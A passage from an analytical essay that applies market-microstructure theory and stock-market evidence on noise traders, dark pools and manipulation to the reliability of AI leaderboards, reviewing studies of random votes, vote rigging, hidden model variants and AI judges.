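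In a market with almost no noise, few people pay for information and traders end up with nearly the same beliefs, so they have little reason to trade. Grossman and Stiglitz point out that a market with running costs would close for lack of business before the noise reached zero.

### When noise drives informed traders away

Noise can also deter informed traders by making it risky to bet against the crowd. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) shows this with two assets that pay the same certain dividend, r. The first always costs 1. The second is in fixed supply, and its price depends on what people will pay. Informed traders know that the second asset is also worth 1, because it pays the same dividend.

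But each trader holds the asset for only one period and then has to sell it to the next generation. Some of those buyers will be noise traders who are too optimistic or too pessimistic, and nobody can predict which. If the noise traders are right on average, the price is

1 + μρ / (1 + r) − 2γμ²σ²ρ / (r(1 + r)²)

where μ is the noise traders' share of the population, ρ is their current error about next period's price, σ²ρ is the variance of that error and γ is everyone's risk aversion. The second term is the effect of the crowd's present mood. The last term is a discount that informed traders demand because the mood may get worse before they sell.

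With r = 0.1, μ = 0.5, γ = 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, an asset that is certainly worth 1 sells for about 0.83 on average. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.4 quadruples the discount and lowers the average price to 0.34. In Kyle's model, by contrast, extra noise does not change how close the price is to the true value.

The short horizon is crucial. Traders who could hold the asset long enough would collect its dividends and wait for the price to recover. De Long and colleagues find that prices approach true value as horizons lengthen, but they suggest that real investors often can't wait, for instance because clients judge money managers on frequent performance reports. The noise also has to affect the whole market. If noise traders made unrelated mistakes about many small assets, informed traders could spread their bets and most of the risk would cancel out.

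Noise traders don't necessarily go broke in this model. If they are moderately optimistic on average, they hold more of the risky asset than informed traders do, so they collect more of the reward for bearing a risk that they create. They can earn higher average returns than informed traders, although the extra return doesn't justify the extra risk. If newcomers copy whichever group did better recently and ignore the risk, noise traders can remain numerous indefinitely.

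One response to noise is to take the asset off the market. In *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1987) suggested that a company may become more valuable by going private, because its value is no longer exposed to erratic market swings.

### What happens when some traders leave the exchange

A *dark pool* is a private venue for off-exchange trading. Regulators have worried that dark pools make public prices less accurate by drawing orders away from exchanges. Zhu (2014), in *Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?*, showed that dark pools can make these prices more accurate, because informed and uninformed traders have different reasons to leave the exchanges.

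In Zhu's model, an exchange always fills an order but charges a *spread*, a markup over the middle price for buyers and a markdown for sellers. The dark pool charges no spread, but it can fill a buy order only if someone in the pool wants to sell. If there are more buyers than sellers, it randomly chooses which buyers trade.

Suppose a pool has 30 uninformed buyers and 30 uninformed sellers, each wanting to trade one share. Then 20 informed traders, who all know the price is about to rise, join the buyers. With 50 buyers and 30 sellers, each buyer has a 60% chance of trading, while every seller trades. An uninformed trader is equally likely to be a buyer or a seller, and so has an 80% chance on average. Informed traders have only a 60% chance because they are always on the same side as each other, and they lose their advantage if they don't trade before the news comes out. The pool therefore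 suits uninformed traders better, although the uninformed sellers lose out by selling just before the price rises.

As uninformed traders leave the exchange, those who remain are more likely to be informed. With 20 informed and 60 uninformed traders, the market maker needs a spread of 20/80, or 25% of the amount by which the news will move the price, to break even. If half the uninformed traders leave for the pool, the spread rises to 20/50, or 40%. Informed orders also become twice as large relative to the random imbalance in the other orders, so the market maker learns more from the total. The exchange becomes more informative and *less liquid*, meaning that trading there costs more. The wider spread discourages some people from buying information, but Zhu proves that the price still gets more accurate when the news is small enough that all informed traders stay on the exchange.

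When the news is worth more, some informed traders also use the pool to avoid the high spread. Prices on the exchange can still become more accurate if the pool attracts proportionally more of the uninformed traders. In one of Zhu's numerical examples, adding a dark pool cut the market maker's typical error from 7.1% of the possible price move to 2.6%. Prices improve only on average, because when a large random imbalance points the wrong way, the market maker trusts it more than before and makes a bigger mistake.

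The result needs several assumptions:

- *Uninformed traders choose freely between venues.* Zhu describes a case with only two levels of impatience among them, in which each group stays where it is. The pool then draws only informed traders off the exchange, and the price gets worse.
- *Informed traders know the truth exactly.* Ye (2016), in *Understanding the Impacts of Dark Pools on Price Discovery*, gives them uncertain information instead. Those with strong evidence trade on the exchange, those with moderate evidence prefer the pool and those with weak evidence don't trade. A pool then improves the public price if most informed traders have strong evidence and harms it if most have only moderate evidence.
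- *Each informed trader is small.* Two other economists with the same surnames, Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Strategic Informed Trading and Dark Pools*, study a single large informed trader. The more valuable this trader's information is, the larger the pool's share of trading becomes and the less the public price reveals.
- *The information is short-lived.* In Zhu's simulations, the improvement shrinks if the truth takes longer to come out.

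These differences may help explain why researchers who measure the effects of off-exchange trading on stock prices have reached conflicting results.

### How a manipulator can improve a price

Even deliberate manipulation can make a price more accurate. In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) model a Kyle-style market in which one trader wants the price to be near some target for reasons outside the market. For example, an oil company might want a prediction market to forecast that a climate policy will fail. The other traders don't know the target exactly.

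If other traders know which way a manipulator leans on average, they allow for it, so the average lean has no effect on prices. The part of the lean they can't predict acts like extra noise. It makes trading on good information more profitable, so traders put more effort into getting information.

Accuracy rises here because of this effort, whereas in Kyle's original model it stays the same. Suppose that Kyle's insider has to do research, and that learning a share q of the variance in the asset's value costs 4q². With Σ0 = 4 and σu = 1, the insider learns 25% of the variance, and the price reveals half of that, about 13%. If a manipulator's unpredictable orders raise σu to 3, the insider learns 52% and the price reveals 26%.

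*Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post about the theory, says that a manipulator who buys pushes the price up if everyone else's behaviour stays the same. But other traders know that manipulators may be present, and they research and trade more in the hope of winning money from them, even before any particular manipulation happens. The post calls this a reasonable presumption, not a guarantee.

One weakness of the model is that real traders with good information may be cautious or short of funds, so a rich manipulator might outlast them. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), an earlier version of the model, explicitly assumes that traders don't mind risk. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) note that prices in prediction markets lean towards the beliefs of the best-funded traders, who aren't always the best informed.

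An accurate price also does little good if decision-makers don't trust it. In the experiment in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers made decisions with the help of market prices. They relied too little on the prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation also led them to choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

### Which results carry over to AI scores

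A trader who corrects a wrong price profits at the expense of the people who were wrong. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) finds a version of this in 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, a prediction market. Bettors bought "yes" too often in markets that mostly ended in "no", and their losses helped cover what market makers lost to better-informed traders. A voter or evaluator who corrects a wrong AI ranking usually gets nothing from the people who were wrong.

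Kyle's result doesn't carry over to arena votes. Suppose good judges prefer model A to model B 64% of the time, giving A a 100-point lead. If an equal number of visitors vote at random, A's win rate drops to 57% and its lead to 49 points. The extra votes shrink the margin of error by about 30%, but the lead halves, so the ranking separates the models about as well as it would with half the good judges and no random voters. In Kyle's market, informed traders would respond to the added noise by placing larger orders. Good judges in an arena have no financial reason to vote more, and blind voting means that someone who is sure a model is underrated can't easily seek it out. The arena resembles Grossman and Stiglitz's case in which the number of informed traders is fixed.

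Random votes still leave the models in the right order if enough people vote, but votes that favour something unrelated to quality, such as longer answers, can produce the wrong order no matter how many people vote.

**Paying for information.** Half of Grossman and Stiglitz's argument applies to public AI scores. When the scores get noisier, a company has more reason to pay for its own tests, and it earns the money back by choosing a better model. But a trader who acts on research moves the price, which reveals some of what the trader knows, while a company that tests ten models and buys the best one doesn't change the public ranking. Sales or usage figures may reveal some of what buyers have learned, though they also reflect prices and habit. Noise can therefore leave individual companies well informed without making the public better informed.

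The temptation to let others pay for information carries over too, which fits Esposito and Zhang's prediction that benchmark producers will invest too little.

**Short horizons.** De Long and colleagues' result applies better to developers than to buyers. A company that uses an underrated model to answer emails benefits immediately, whatever the model's ranking. A start-up that has built an underrated model may need investors before the ranking improves, much as the informed traders in De Long and colleagues' model have to sell before the price recovers. The start-up may decide that chasing a higher rank is safer than waiting, which could take a long time because rankings have no equivalent of the payout that shows everyone what an asset was worth.

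**Leaving for private venues.** Zhu's reassuring result probably doesn't carry over to private AI tests. Informed traders avoid dark pools because they want to trade in the same direction and can't all find a counterparty. Private AI tests have no such limit, since a thousand companies can all find that the same model is best and all buy it. Private tests also require money and skilled staff, so the users who leave the public ranking are likely to be among the best informed. These users are more like Ye and Zhu's large informed trader than Zhu's uninformed traders.

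However, a trader's orders help set the price, while reading a leaderboard adds no information to the ranking. The ranking therefore loses none when a company that only read it stops doing so. It may even improve slightly, because in Frankel and Kartik's model developers have less reason to game a score that fewer people act on. The ranking loses information when the people who leave used to vote, check test questions or publish their own results.

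**Manipulation.** Hanson and Oprea's argument fails for an ordinary leaderboard because nobody can win money from a manipulator by voting the other way. Some people do gain from exposing a manipulated score, such as rival developers and researchers who publish what they find. An operator could pay voters for accurate judgements, but it would need an independent way to tell which were accurate. Betting contracts on which model will lead a ranking don't solve this, because they reward people for predicting the ranking, including its mistakes. The experiment on mistrust is more likely to apply to AI scores because it concerns the people who read a signal, not those who produce it. Serious users might stop relying on an accurate leaderboard because they suspect someone has manipulated it.

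## What stock market data show

Noise attracts informed traders in Kyle's model but can deter them in De Long and colleagues' model. In Zhu's model, moving trades to a private venue can make the public price more informative, but only under conditions that may not hold. Stock market data suggest that noise alone doesn't drive informed investors away, though they tend to avoid stocks that are both noisy and hard to research. The best available study of private trading finds that it harms public prices only when there is a lot of it, and finds no harm from very large negotiated trades.

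### Stocks that individuals trade heavily

*The Retail Habitat* (Laarits and Sammon, 2022) ranks US stocks by how much of their trading comes from *retail investors*, individuals who trade with their own money. The March 2024 draft covers ordinary shares on the major exchanges from 2007 to 2021. The trading records don't name the traders, but many retail trades can be identified by their prices. Brokers usually pass retail orders to trading firms that fill them at a fraction of a cent better than the best public price, and institutions such as pension funds rarely get such prices. A trade at $20.001, for example, was probably a retail sale. The method misses some retail trades, but the ranking agrees well with records of who owns the shares and with data from Robinhood, a trading app popular with individuals.

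Retail trades made up about 8% of volume in the average stock. In recent years the figure has been about 2% in the least retail-heavy fifth of stocks and about 20% in the most retail-heavy fifth. A stock in that top fifth had a 66% chance of still being there a year later and an almost 90% chance of being in the top two fifths.

Prices in the most retail-heavy fifth responded about 40% less to earnings news than prices in the middle fifth. An earnings surprise that moved a typical middle stock by 1% moved a retail-heavy one by about 0.6%. The difference remained after controlling for other company characteristics, and it held for companies of almost every size.

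Laarits and Sammon argue that this happens because retail investors favour companies that are hard for anyone to value, not because noise drowns out information. More of these companies' worth is in intangibles such as patents and know-how, and they expect more of their profits in the distant future. Their earnings surprises vary more than three times as much as those of the least retail-heavy stocks, and professional analysts' forecasts disagree almost five times as much. Individual analysts are also less accurate about retail-heavy companies than about the others they cover. This year's profit is a relatively poor guide to what such a company is worth, so a weak response to it may be partly correct. Investors may also be ignoring or misreading the news, and the 40% figure doesn't separate these possibilities.

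*The retail habitat* (2025), the published version of the paper, models how an informed investor divides limited attention among five stocks. If all five are equally easy to research, the investor concentrates on the noisiest, as Kyle's theory predicts. If the noisiest are also the hardest to research, the investor may do the opposite. Adding a fixed cost of following each stock can make the investor drop the two noisiest completely instead of just giving them less attention.

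Kyle's formulas show that the difficulty of research can easily outweigh the effect of noise. Suppose two stocks each have a variance in value of 4. Noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first stock and 3 in the second, but research reveals 50% of the variance in the first stock's value and only 5% in the second's. The informed investor's average profit is 0.71 in the first stock and 0.67 in the second, so the first is the better choice even before counting the cost of research. The price explains 25% of the variance in value for the first stock and 2.5% for the second. Reducing the second stock's noise to the level of the first would leave its figure at 2.5%, although someone comparing the two would probably blame the noise for the difference.

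How far institutions stay away is less clear. They own a smaller share of retail-heavy companies, but these companies' shares change hands more often than others, and the trades the method identifies as retail account for less than half of the extra trading. Some of the remaining trades will be retail trades that the method missed, and others will come from dealers. The clearest sign of withdrawal comes just before earnings announcements, when retail investors' share of trading in these stocks rises even though they don't trade an unusually large fraction of the company's shares. This implies that institutions are trading less. Trading costs in these stocks also rise around announcements, which gives institutions good reason to be cautious.

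Retail orders are not pure noise, so retail trading is an imperfect measure of noise, as the number of casual voters in an arena would be. Stocks that retail investors bought heavily before an announcement later outperformed those they sold heavily. Laarits and Sammon attribute about half of the difference to the reward for taking the other side of trades that someone else was keen to make, and half to possible private information.

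AI rankings could easily produce the same confusion. Experts may pay less attention to a creative writing ranking than to a programming one, and the writing ranking may also be noisier. But if writing quality is expensive to judge, removing the casual voters wouldn't necessarily bring the experts back. A better test would follow one ranking before and after a sudden change in its number of casual voters.

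### A burst of uninformed trading

Fang, Madsen and Shao (2024) do something close to this for stocks in *Is It All Noise?*, a study of newspaper advertisements. They noticed that many companies advertise in the *Wall Street Journal* on the same day each week, and that retail investors trade more in a company's shares when its advertisement appears. Much of this advertising contains no news. The software company Oracle, for instance, ran the same image every Thursday for ten weeks in 2013, and advertisements placed at weekly intervals had a 62% chance of duplicating an earlier one.

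Fang and colleagues used advertisements from April 2009 to October 2013. They compared trading in a company's shares seven days after it advertised, when another advertisement was likely, with trading in the same shares at other times. Because they compared each company with itself, differences in how hard companies are to value can't explain the results.

The number of retail trades rose by 1.9% over the two days starting on the expected advertising day. Buying and selling stayed roughly in balance, as expected if people were reacting to a reminder rather than to news. A measure of informed trading also rose, by 0.7%. It comes from a machine-learning system trained on trading from periods when informed investors were known to be active. Trading in options, which informed investors often use, also increased, while price impact fell by 2.3%.

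A version of Kyle's model by Pierre Collin-Dufresne and Vyacheslav Fos predicts this behavior when the amount of noise changes from day to day. An investor whose information will stay secret for a while can wait for a noisy day, when it is easier to trade without moving the price. Prices became slightly more volatile on the advertising days but showed no extra tendency to reverse afterwards, which is consistent with informed trades moving them.

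The effects are small, however. The rise in informed trading was a quarter of the rise on other news days and about 2% of the rise on days with earnings announcements. Investors may also have moved some of this trading from other days. The study therefore shows that a burst of noise doesn't deter informed investors, but not that noise increases total informed trading or makes prices more accurate over the year.

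### Excitement before earnings

Noise did make stock prices less informative about upcoming earnings in a study of StockTwits, a social network for investors. Lopez Avila, Martineau and Mondria (2025), summarised in Harbourfront Technologies' *When More Information Hurts* (2026), examined posts around earnings announcements from 2013 to 2022. The posts were too optimistic and didn't predict companies' results. Retail investors nevertheless bought stocks that got attention on the site, pushing prices up by 0.58% before the announcements.

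Unlike the traders in the advertising study, the StockTwits crowd leaned in one direction. Roughly balanced buying and selling helps informed investors hide their trades and does little to move the price from its true value, but one-sided buying pushes the price away from that value unless others sell. In Hanson and Oprea's model of manipulators, other traders correct for any lean they can predict, so the drift suggests that too few investors recognised the optimism or too few were willing to bet against it. Betting against it just before an announcement is risky because the results might be good. In retail-heavy stocks especially, results are hard to predict and trading is expensive.

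How long the noise lasts also matters. An advertisement produces two days of extra trading, so an informed investor can profit from it and get out. When noise is constant, no day is especially good for trading, and anyone who bets against the crowd risks its mood getting worse, as in De Long and colleagues' model. Fang and colleagues use this distinction to explain why their result differs from that of Foucault, Sraer and Thesmar (2011), who found that price impact fell when retail trading decreased. Laarits and Sammon similarly suggest that institutions struggle to hold bets against retail investors for long enough, because retail investors keep buying or selling the same stocks.

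The evidence on whether retail investors know anything appears to conflict. Laarits and Sammon found that their orders partly predict what happens after earnings announcements, while the StockTwits posts did not predict company results. These findings can both be true. Laarits and Sammon compared stocks that retail investors bought with stocks they sold, so if retail investors are equally overoptimistic about every stock, the excess cancels out. Also, only some retail investors trade because of social media.

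### When private trading harms the public price

Economists call trading *dark* when nobody else can see the orders beforehand. *Dark trading and price discovery*, by Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, examines how it affects public prices in Australia. Unlike US data, data from the main Australian exchange let them identify every dark trade, with times accurate to a thousandth of a second. The study separates ordinary dark trades from *block trades*, which are very large trades that brokers negotiate privately.

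Low levels of ordinary dark trading did not make public prices less accurate and may even have made them more accurate. Harm began when dark trading exceeded about 10% of the dollar value traded in a stock, and most stocks in the sample were below that level. Block trades showed no such harm, and moving up to about 40% of a stock's trading into private blocks could make public prices more accurate.

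Stocks with more dark trading might also differ from other stocks in other ways, so Comerton-Forde and Putniņš used a statistical method that isolates changes in dark trading that had outside causes. Their result held for large and small companies, and in both the earlier and later parts of their data.

The study supports the first half of Zhu's argument. Dark orders carried less information than orders on the exchange, so informed traders made up a larger share of those who stayed on the exchange, and spreads there widened. In Zhu's model, the price can still become more accurate, partly because all the informed traders know the same thing. Real investors discover different things, and they may never make some of these discoveries if wider spreads make research less profitable. That could explain why a little dark trading is harmless but a lot is harmful.

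Block trades may be different because many of them would never have taken place on the exchange. A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares might not display the order publicly for fear of driving the price down. If a broker finds a private buyer for those shares, the public market loses little.

The 10% threshold is only a rough guide for other markets. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš cite an economist at Nasdaq, an exchange company that competes with dark venues, who said dark trading starts to harm US markets at 40%. He was referring to how well investors' orders are filled, not how accurate prices are. They also cite a US study by O'Hara and Ye (2011) that linked more off-exchange trading to lower costs and more accurate prices.

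A decade later, *Does Off-Exchange Trading Affect Prices and Liquidity on Exchanges?* (2025), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, calls the effect on exchanges "unclear". It describes work by Reed Douglas, a researcher at the office, on *odd lots*, which are orders for fewer than 100 shares. For the most heavily traded stocks, off-exchange trades often got better prices than the exchanges could have offered. But just before such a trade, sometimes by only a few milliseconds, traders cancelled the most attractive odd-lot orders on the exchanges. The number of odd-lot orders rose while their value fell, and conditions usually returned to normal within half a second.

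Douglas's results show why investors keep moving off the exchanges. Each one can get a better deal by leaving, whatever happens to the public price. The results cover only what investors pay, so they don't show whether prices reflect companies' true value.

Private AI evaluation may harm the public more than dark trading does. Firms report dark trades once they are complete, so everyone eventually learns the price and size. A company that privately tests ten AI models usually has no duty to report anything.

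### How much trading has left the exchanges

Off-exchange trading made up 50.6% of all US share trading in 2025, up 3.6 percentage points from the year before, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026). Cboe, which runs several exchanges, says this was the first year the share was above half.

Most off-exchange trading in the US happens in places very different from dark pools, so this doesn't put the US at five times the Australian threshold. Dealers who trade directly with customers, including the firms that fill retail orders, handled 81.3% of it. *Alternative trading systems*, which include dark pools, handled the other 18.7%, or about 9.5% of all US share trading. *Let There Be Light*, a review by Rosenblatt, a brokerage that tracks these venues, uses a broader definition that includes pools run by single dealers, and puts dark pools at 17.74%. The US is therefore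 just below 10% on one definition and well above it on the other. Neither figure matches the Australian measure exactly, since both count shares instead of dollars and average across all stocks.

Off-exchange trading makes up a larger part of the US market when measured by number of shares than by dollar value, because low-priced shares trade in large numbers. SIFMA's *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026* (2026) reports that the three largest exchange groups handled 45.1% of US shares traded in February 2026 but 51.2% of their value.

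Rosenblatt found that block trading on alternative trading systems fell to record lows as a share of the market in 2025, even as dark pools in general grew. If the Australian results apply to the US, dark trading is shifting away from harmless block trades and toward trades that may do harm.

Some dark pools now contain *private rooms*, where the organiser decides who may trade. *Darker than a dark pool?* (2025), a Bloomberg report published in The Star, says that nobody knows how many rooms exist or how much trading they handle, but that brokers, hedge funds and asset managers are adopting them quickly. The rooms at one dark pool operator, IntelligentCross, handled more trading than each of nine rival operators did in total. An executive at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that 15% of the shares traded by the bank's algorithms went through a private room.

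Traders use the rooms mainly to avoid counterparties who are faster or better informed. Keeping informed traders out of a room sends more of them back to the exchange, which produces by design the same sorting that Comerton-Forde and Putniņš observed. The rooms also depend on the exchanges, because most rooms set their prices halfway between the best public offers to buy and sell.

Some trading moved back to the exchanges in early 2026. The off-exchange share fell to 46.6% in March, its lowest since June 2024, according to Virtu's *US Market Structure Monthly* (2026). Liquidnet's *Liquidity Landscape (US edition)* (2026) shows that the decline came from trading through dealers, which fell from 38% of the market in 2025 to 34%. Alternative trading systems, which include dark pools, rose from 12% to 14%. Liquidnet also found a drop in trading in shares priced below a dollar, which it links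 to less retail activity off the exchanges. The overall figure could therefore suggest a return to public venues even though the private venues that institutions use were growing.

The return didn't last. Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026) puts the off-exchange share at 50.1% in July, and Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026) reports a further rise of 0.39 percentage points in August, which would bring it to about 50.5%. In October, Traders Magazine's *STA Panels Assess Non-Traditional Liquidity* (2026) described off-exchange venues as still gaining ground. The shift has gone further in Britain, by a different measure. Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA*, reported figures from the financial regulator showing that only 27% of the value of UK share trading in October went through central order books, where traders' orders queue by price. The regulator warned that scattered trading makes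 it harder for firms to judge how easily they can buy or sell.

Even on an exchange, some orders are hidden. On Cboe's exchanges, hidden orders made up 17.2% of the volume in 2025. US regulators tried to encourage displayed orders with a rule that stops exchanges from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) now proposes to abolish the rule in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). The SEC says the percentage of orders that trade against hidden ones has consistently increased since the rule took effect, both on and off the exchanges.

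## Experiments on how easily AI rankings move

Researchers who study AI rankings can change some of the votes in a copy of an arena's records and recalculate the ranking, whereas economists who study noise in markets have to wait for something like a newspaper advertisement to disturb trading. This makes it easy to measure how far ranks move, but a large move in rank may reflect a tiny change in rating, as the wide spread of possible ranks for Kimi K3.1 Pro showed.

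Most of the experiments show mix-ups among near-tied models, which harm few decisions. A buyer who picks a model 10 points worse than another gets the less popular answer in about 51% of comparisons. A ranking that put a model 100 points behind on top would do much more damage, because the buyer would get the less popular answer in 64% of comparisons.

### Careless and arbitrary votes

Careless voters are the closest thing an arena has to noise traders. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated careless voting using about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. They treated the existing ranking as correct, replaced some of the votes with random ones and followed three models. With 1% random votes, no model moved more than two places. With 10%, one fell from 36th to 41st, another rose from 39th to 34th and the third stayed at 21st.

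The moves in opposite directions look like chance, because random votes shrink the gaps between ratings without favouring any model. The models in this data had only about 1,700 votes each on average, less than half as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro had when its rank was so uncertain. The experiment therefore shows near-tied models changing places, but not how often this happens on the live site, because nobody knows what share of real voters are careless.

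The results in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) seem more reassuring. In its simulations, rankings stayed close to the best achievable even when 30% of the outcomes were random. When the remaining judgements were fairly consistent, up to 40% of outcomes could be random before the ranking error exceeded 0.05, on a scale where a random order scores about 0.5. This tolerance depended partly on choosing which pairs to compare so as to learn as much as possible.

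The two results are compatible because a ranking can be nearly perfect overall while individual ranks are still off by several places. If an error of 0.05 means that 5% of pairs are in the wrong order, a table of 64 models has about 100 such pairs, and the average model is in the wrong order relative to about three others.

If careless voting had increased, the stronger model's share of decisive votes would have fallen towards half. That share held steady in the live votes from 2024 that Chen and colleagues studied, so a large rise in careless voting that year is unlikely. However, careless voting could have been common all along, and the records stop in August 2024.

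Careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear instructions and unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students' agreement ranged from −12 to 27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues argue that such votes are still informative, because an even split suggests that the two models are about equally good at that kind of question. But an operator can't tell from a single odd vote whether the voter was careless or had unusual taste. Comparing each voter's overall ranking of models with everyone else's may work better.

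### Removing a handful of votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searches for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ranking exactly. Because of this recalculation, every change it reports is real, though it may miss some fragile rankings.

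Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change which model ranked first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and in each deleted vote the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have the most influence because surprising results affect a Bradley-Terry rating more, as they do an Elo rating. Losing a match the model had a 95% chance of winning has almost twice the effect of losing to an equal.

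| Data | Who judged | Results removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None needed | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

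These are worst cases. Someone deleting two Chatbot Arena votes at random would pick that particular pair about once in 1.65 billion tries. The basketball ranking is fragile too, even though it has no careless voters. The test mostly detects a small gap between first and second place, and Huang and colleagues confirm that rankings with small gaps tend to be more fragile.

They suggest that MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully written questions, is sturdier because experts judged the answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with AI judges also held up well. MT-bench compares only six models, which may differ more in ability.

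### Coordinated votes

Deliberate manipulation can move a model further than random votes do, because all the extra votes push the same way. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) took about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and added 20,000 more (a little over 1%) designed to help one target model. When the simulated voters knew which models they were judging, the most effective strategies raised the target by about ten places on average. The targets were mostly low-ranked, at about 92nd on average.

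The gain fell to between four and six places when the voters couldn't identify the models in half of the matches. Adding 100,000 ordinary votes at the same time lowered the target by only about one place. In a smaller simulation closer to real conditions, with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the average gain was three to five places.

The defences worked only partly. Suspending users who voted in a repetitive pattern removed about 80% of the gain from the crudest strategy. The best strategies still gained six places or more after votes that contradicted past results were discarded. Such a filter would probably have removed the two upsets that Huang and colleagues found, but it also discards honest upsets, which makes strong models look further ahead than they are.

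Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested three kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models:

- *Biased votes*, making up to about 10% of the total, raised models by as many as 20 places. Gains of two or three places often took less than 2%.
- *Extra entries*, in the form of ten copies of some other model, raised models by as many as 15 places.
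- *A skewed mix of prompts* also raised models by as many as 15 places, even though every vote was honest.

Extra entries and skewed prompts together raised one model by 45 places in a table of 55. A model that climbs that far must start near the bottom and finish in the top ten, so this is the clearest demonstration that manipulation can lift a much worse model close to the top. The result was exceptional, since only nine models gained more than ten places from the combination. Models just below a dense cluster of ratings were the easiest to move, so many of the large jumps in rank again came from small changes in rating.

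Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total, so larger rankings are harder to manipulate. If gaining two or three places takes 2% of the votes, it would take about 185,000 in Arena's text ranking, which has 9.2 million. Specialised rankings with around 100,000 votes are much easier to manipulate. A newly listed model's rating may be too, even in a large ranking, because it depends on that model's own few thousand votes.

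For ethical reasons, none of these teams tried to change a live ranking, so the simulations don't show how well Arena's checks would work. Zhao and colleagues did get automated votes past the site's bot checks in October 2024, but they voted "tie" each time to avoid distorting the results.

A model's rank also depends on which other models are included, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or excluding one family of models could move another model by up to four places, although some of this was chance. Weighting the votes differently, which they tested as a defence against extra entries, cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raised the average gain, from 2.74 to 2.81.

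### Unreported tries and the winner's curse

A developer can also gain points without dishonest votes by testing several variants and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 variants before one release. Luck inflates the best score, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*, and the size of this effect can be calculated.

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 5 points, about what a ±10-point margin implies. The average score is right, but the highest of the ten will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or 7.7 points, too high. That is more than the seven-point gap between first and second place in Arena's text ranking on 22 November.

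The bias is smaller if the variants' errors are alike, as they often are when the variants come from the same base model. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the bias shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

| Variants tested | Unrelated errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 27 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

Testing variants can also find a model that really is better. If true quality varies among the ten variants with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the errors are unrelated, the winner will on average score 10.9 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will reflect better quality.

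On an arena, the bias from luck shrinks as new votes come in. If a model collects as many votes after its release as before, about half of the bias remains. On a static benchmark, all of the bias remains because the published score never changes.

The bias also grows slowly with the number of tries. Even 1,000 equally good variants with unrelated errors would add only about 16 points. Hidden tries can therefore change the order of nearly tied models, but they can't move a model from 100 points behind into first place.

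Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tested or how similar they were, so they can't calculate the corrected lead. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many variants a developer could have tested in secret before a lead stopped being statistically convincing. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages scores from six static tests, 391 of 394 leads by one model over the next were too small to be convincing even if the developer had hidden no variants. The typical lead was 0.17 standard errors, well below the roughly 1.64 needed to be convincing.

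The top model's lead was 2.61 standard errors. If the hidden variants were moderately similar, that lead would remain convincing with about 13 to 17 of them, but not with 27. The third-placed model's lead was 1.81 standard errors and would be unconvincing with three. In a newer version of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors remained convincing with 27 variants under the same assumptions. An unconvincing lead means that the test can't distinguish the two models, though one may still be better.

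The size of the bias depends heavily on how similar the variants are, and it is easy to measure the wrong similarity. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 across individual questions but 0.46 for the average score that would determine the ranking. A maths test with relatively few questions produced 91% of the random variation in that average, and the variants' errors were less alike on that test. In the worked example with ten variants, using 0.90 instead of 0.46 would underestimate the bias, giving 2.4 points instead of about 5.7. But when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger test instead of single questions, the correlation for the average score rose to 0.92.

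### Rankings made by AI judges

Many benchmarks replace human voters with an AI model that compares the answers. This removes votes from bored visitors but adds other kinds of noise. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined Arena-Hard Auto, which uses 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. The researchers had four AI judges score answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and give an overall verdict. They then measured how well the five scores explained the verdict.

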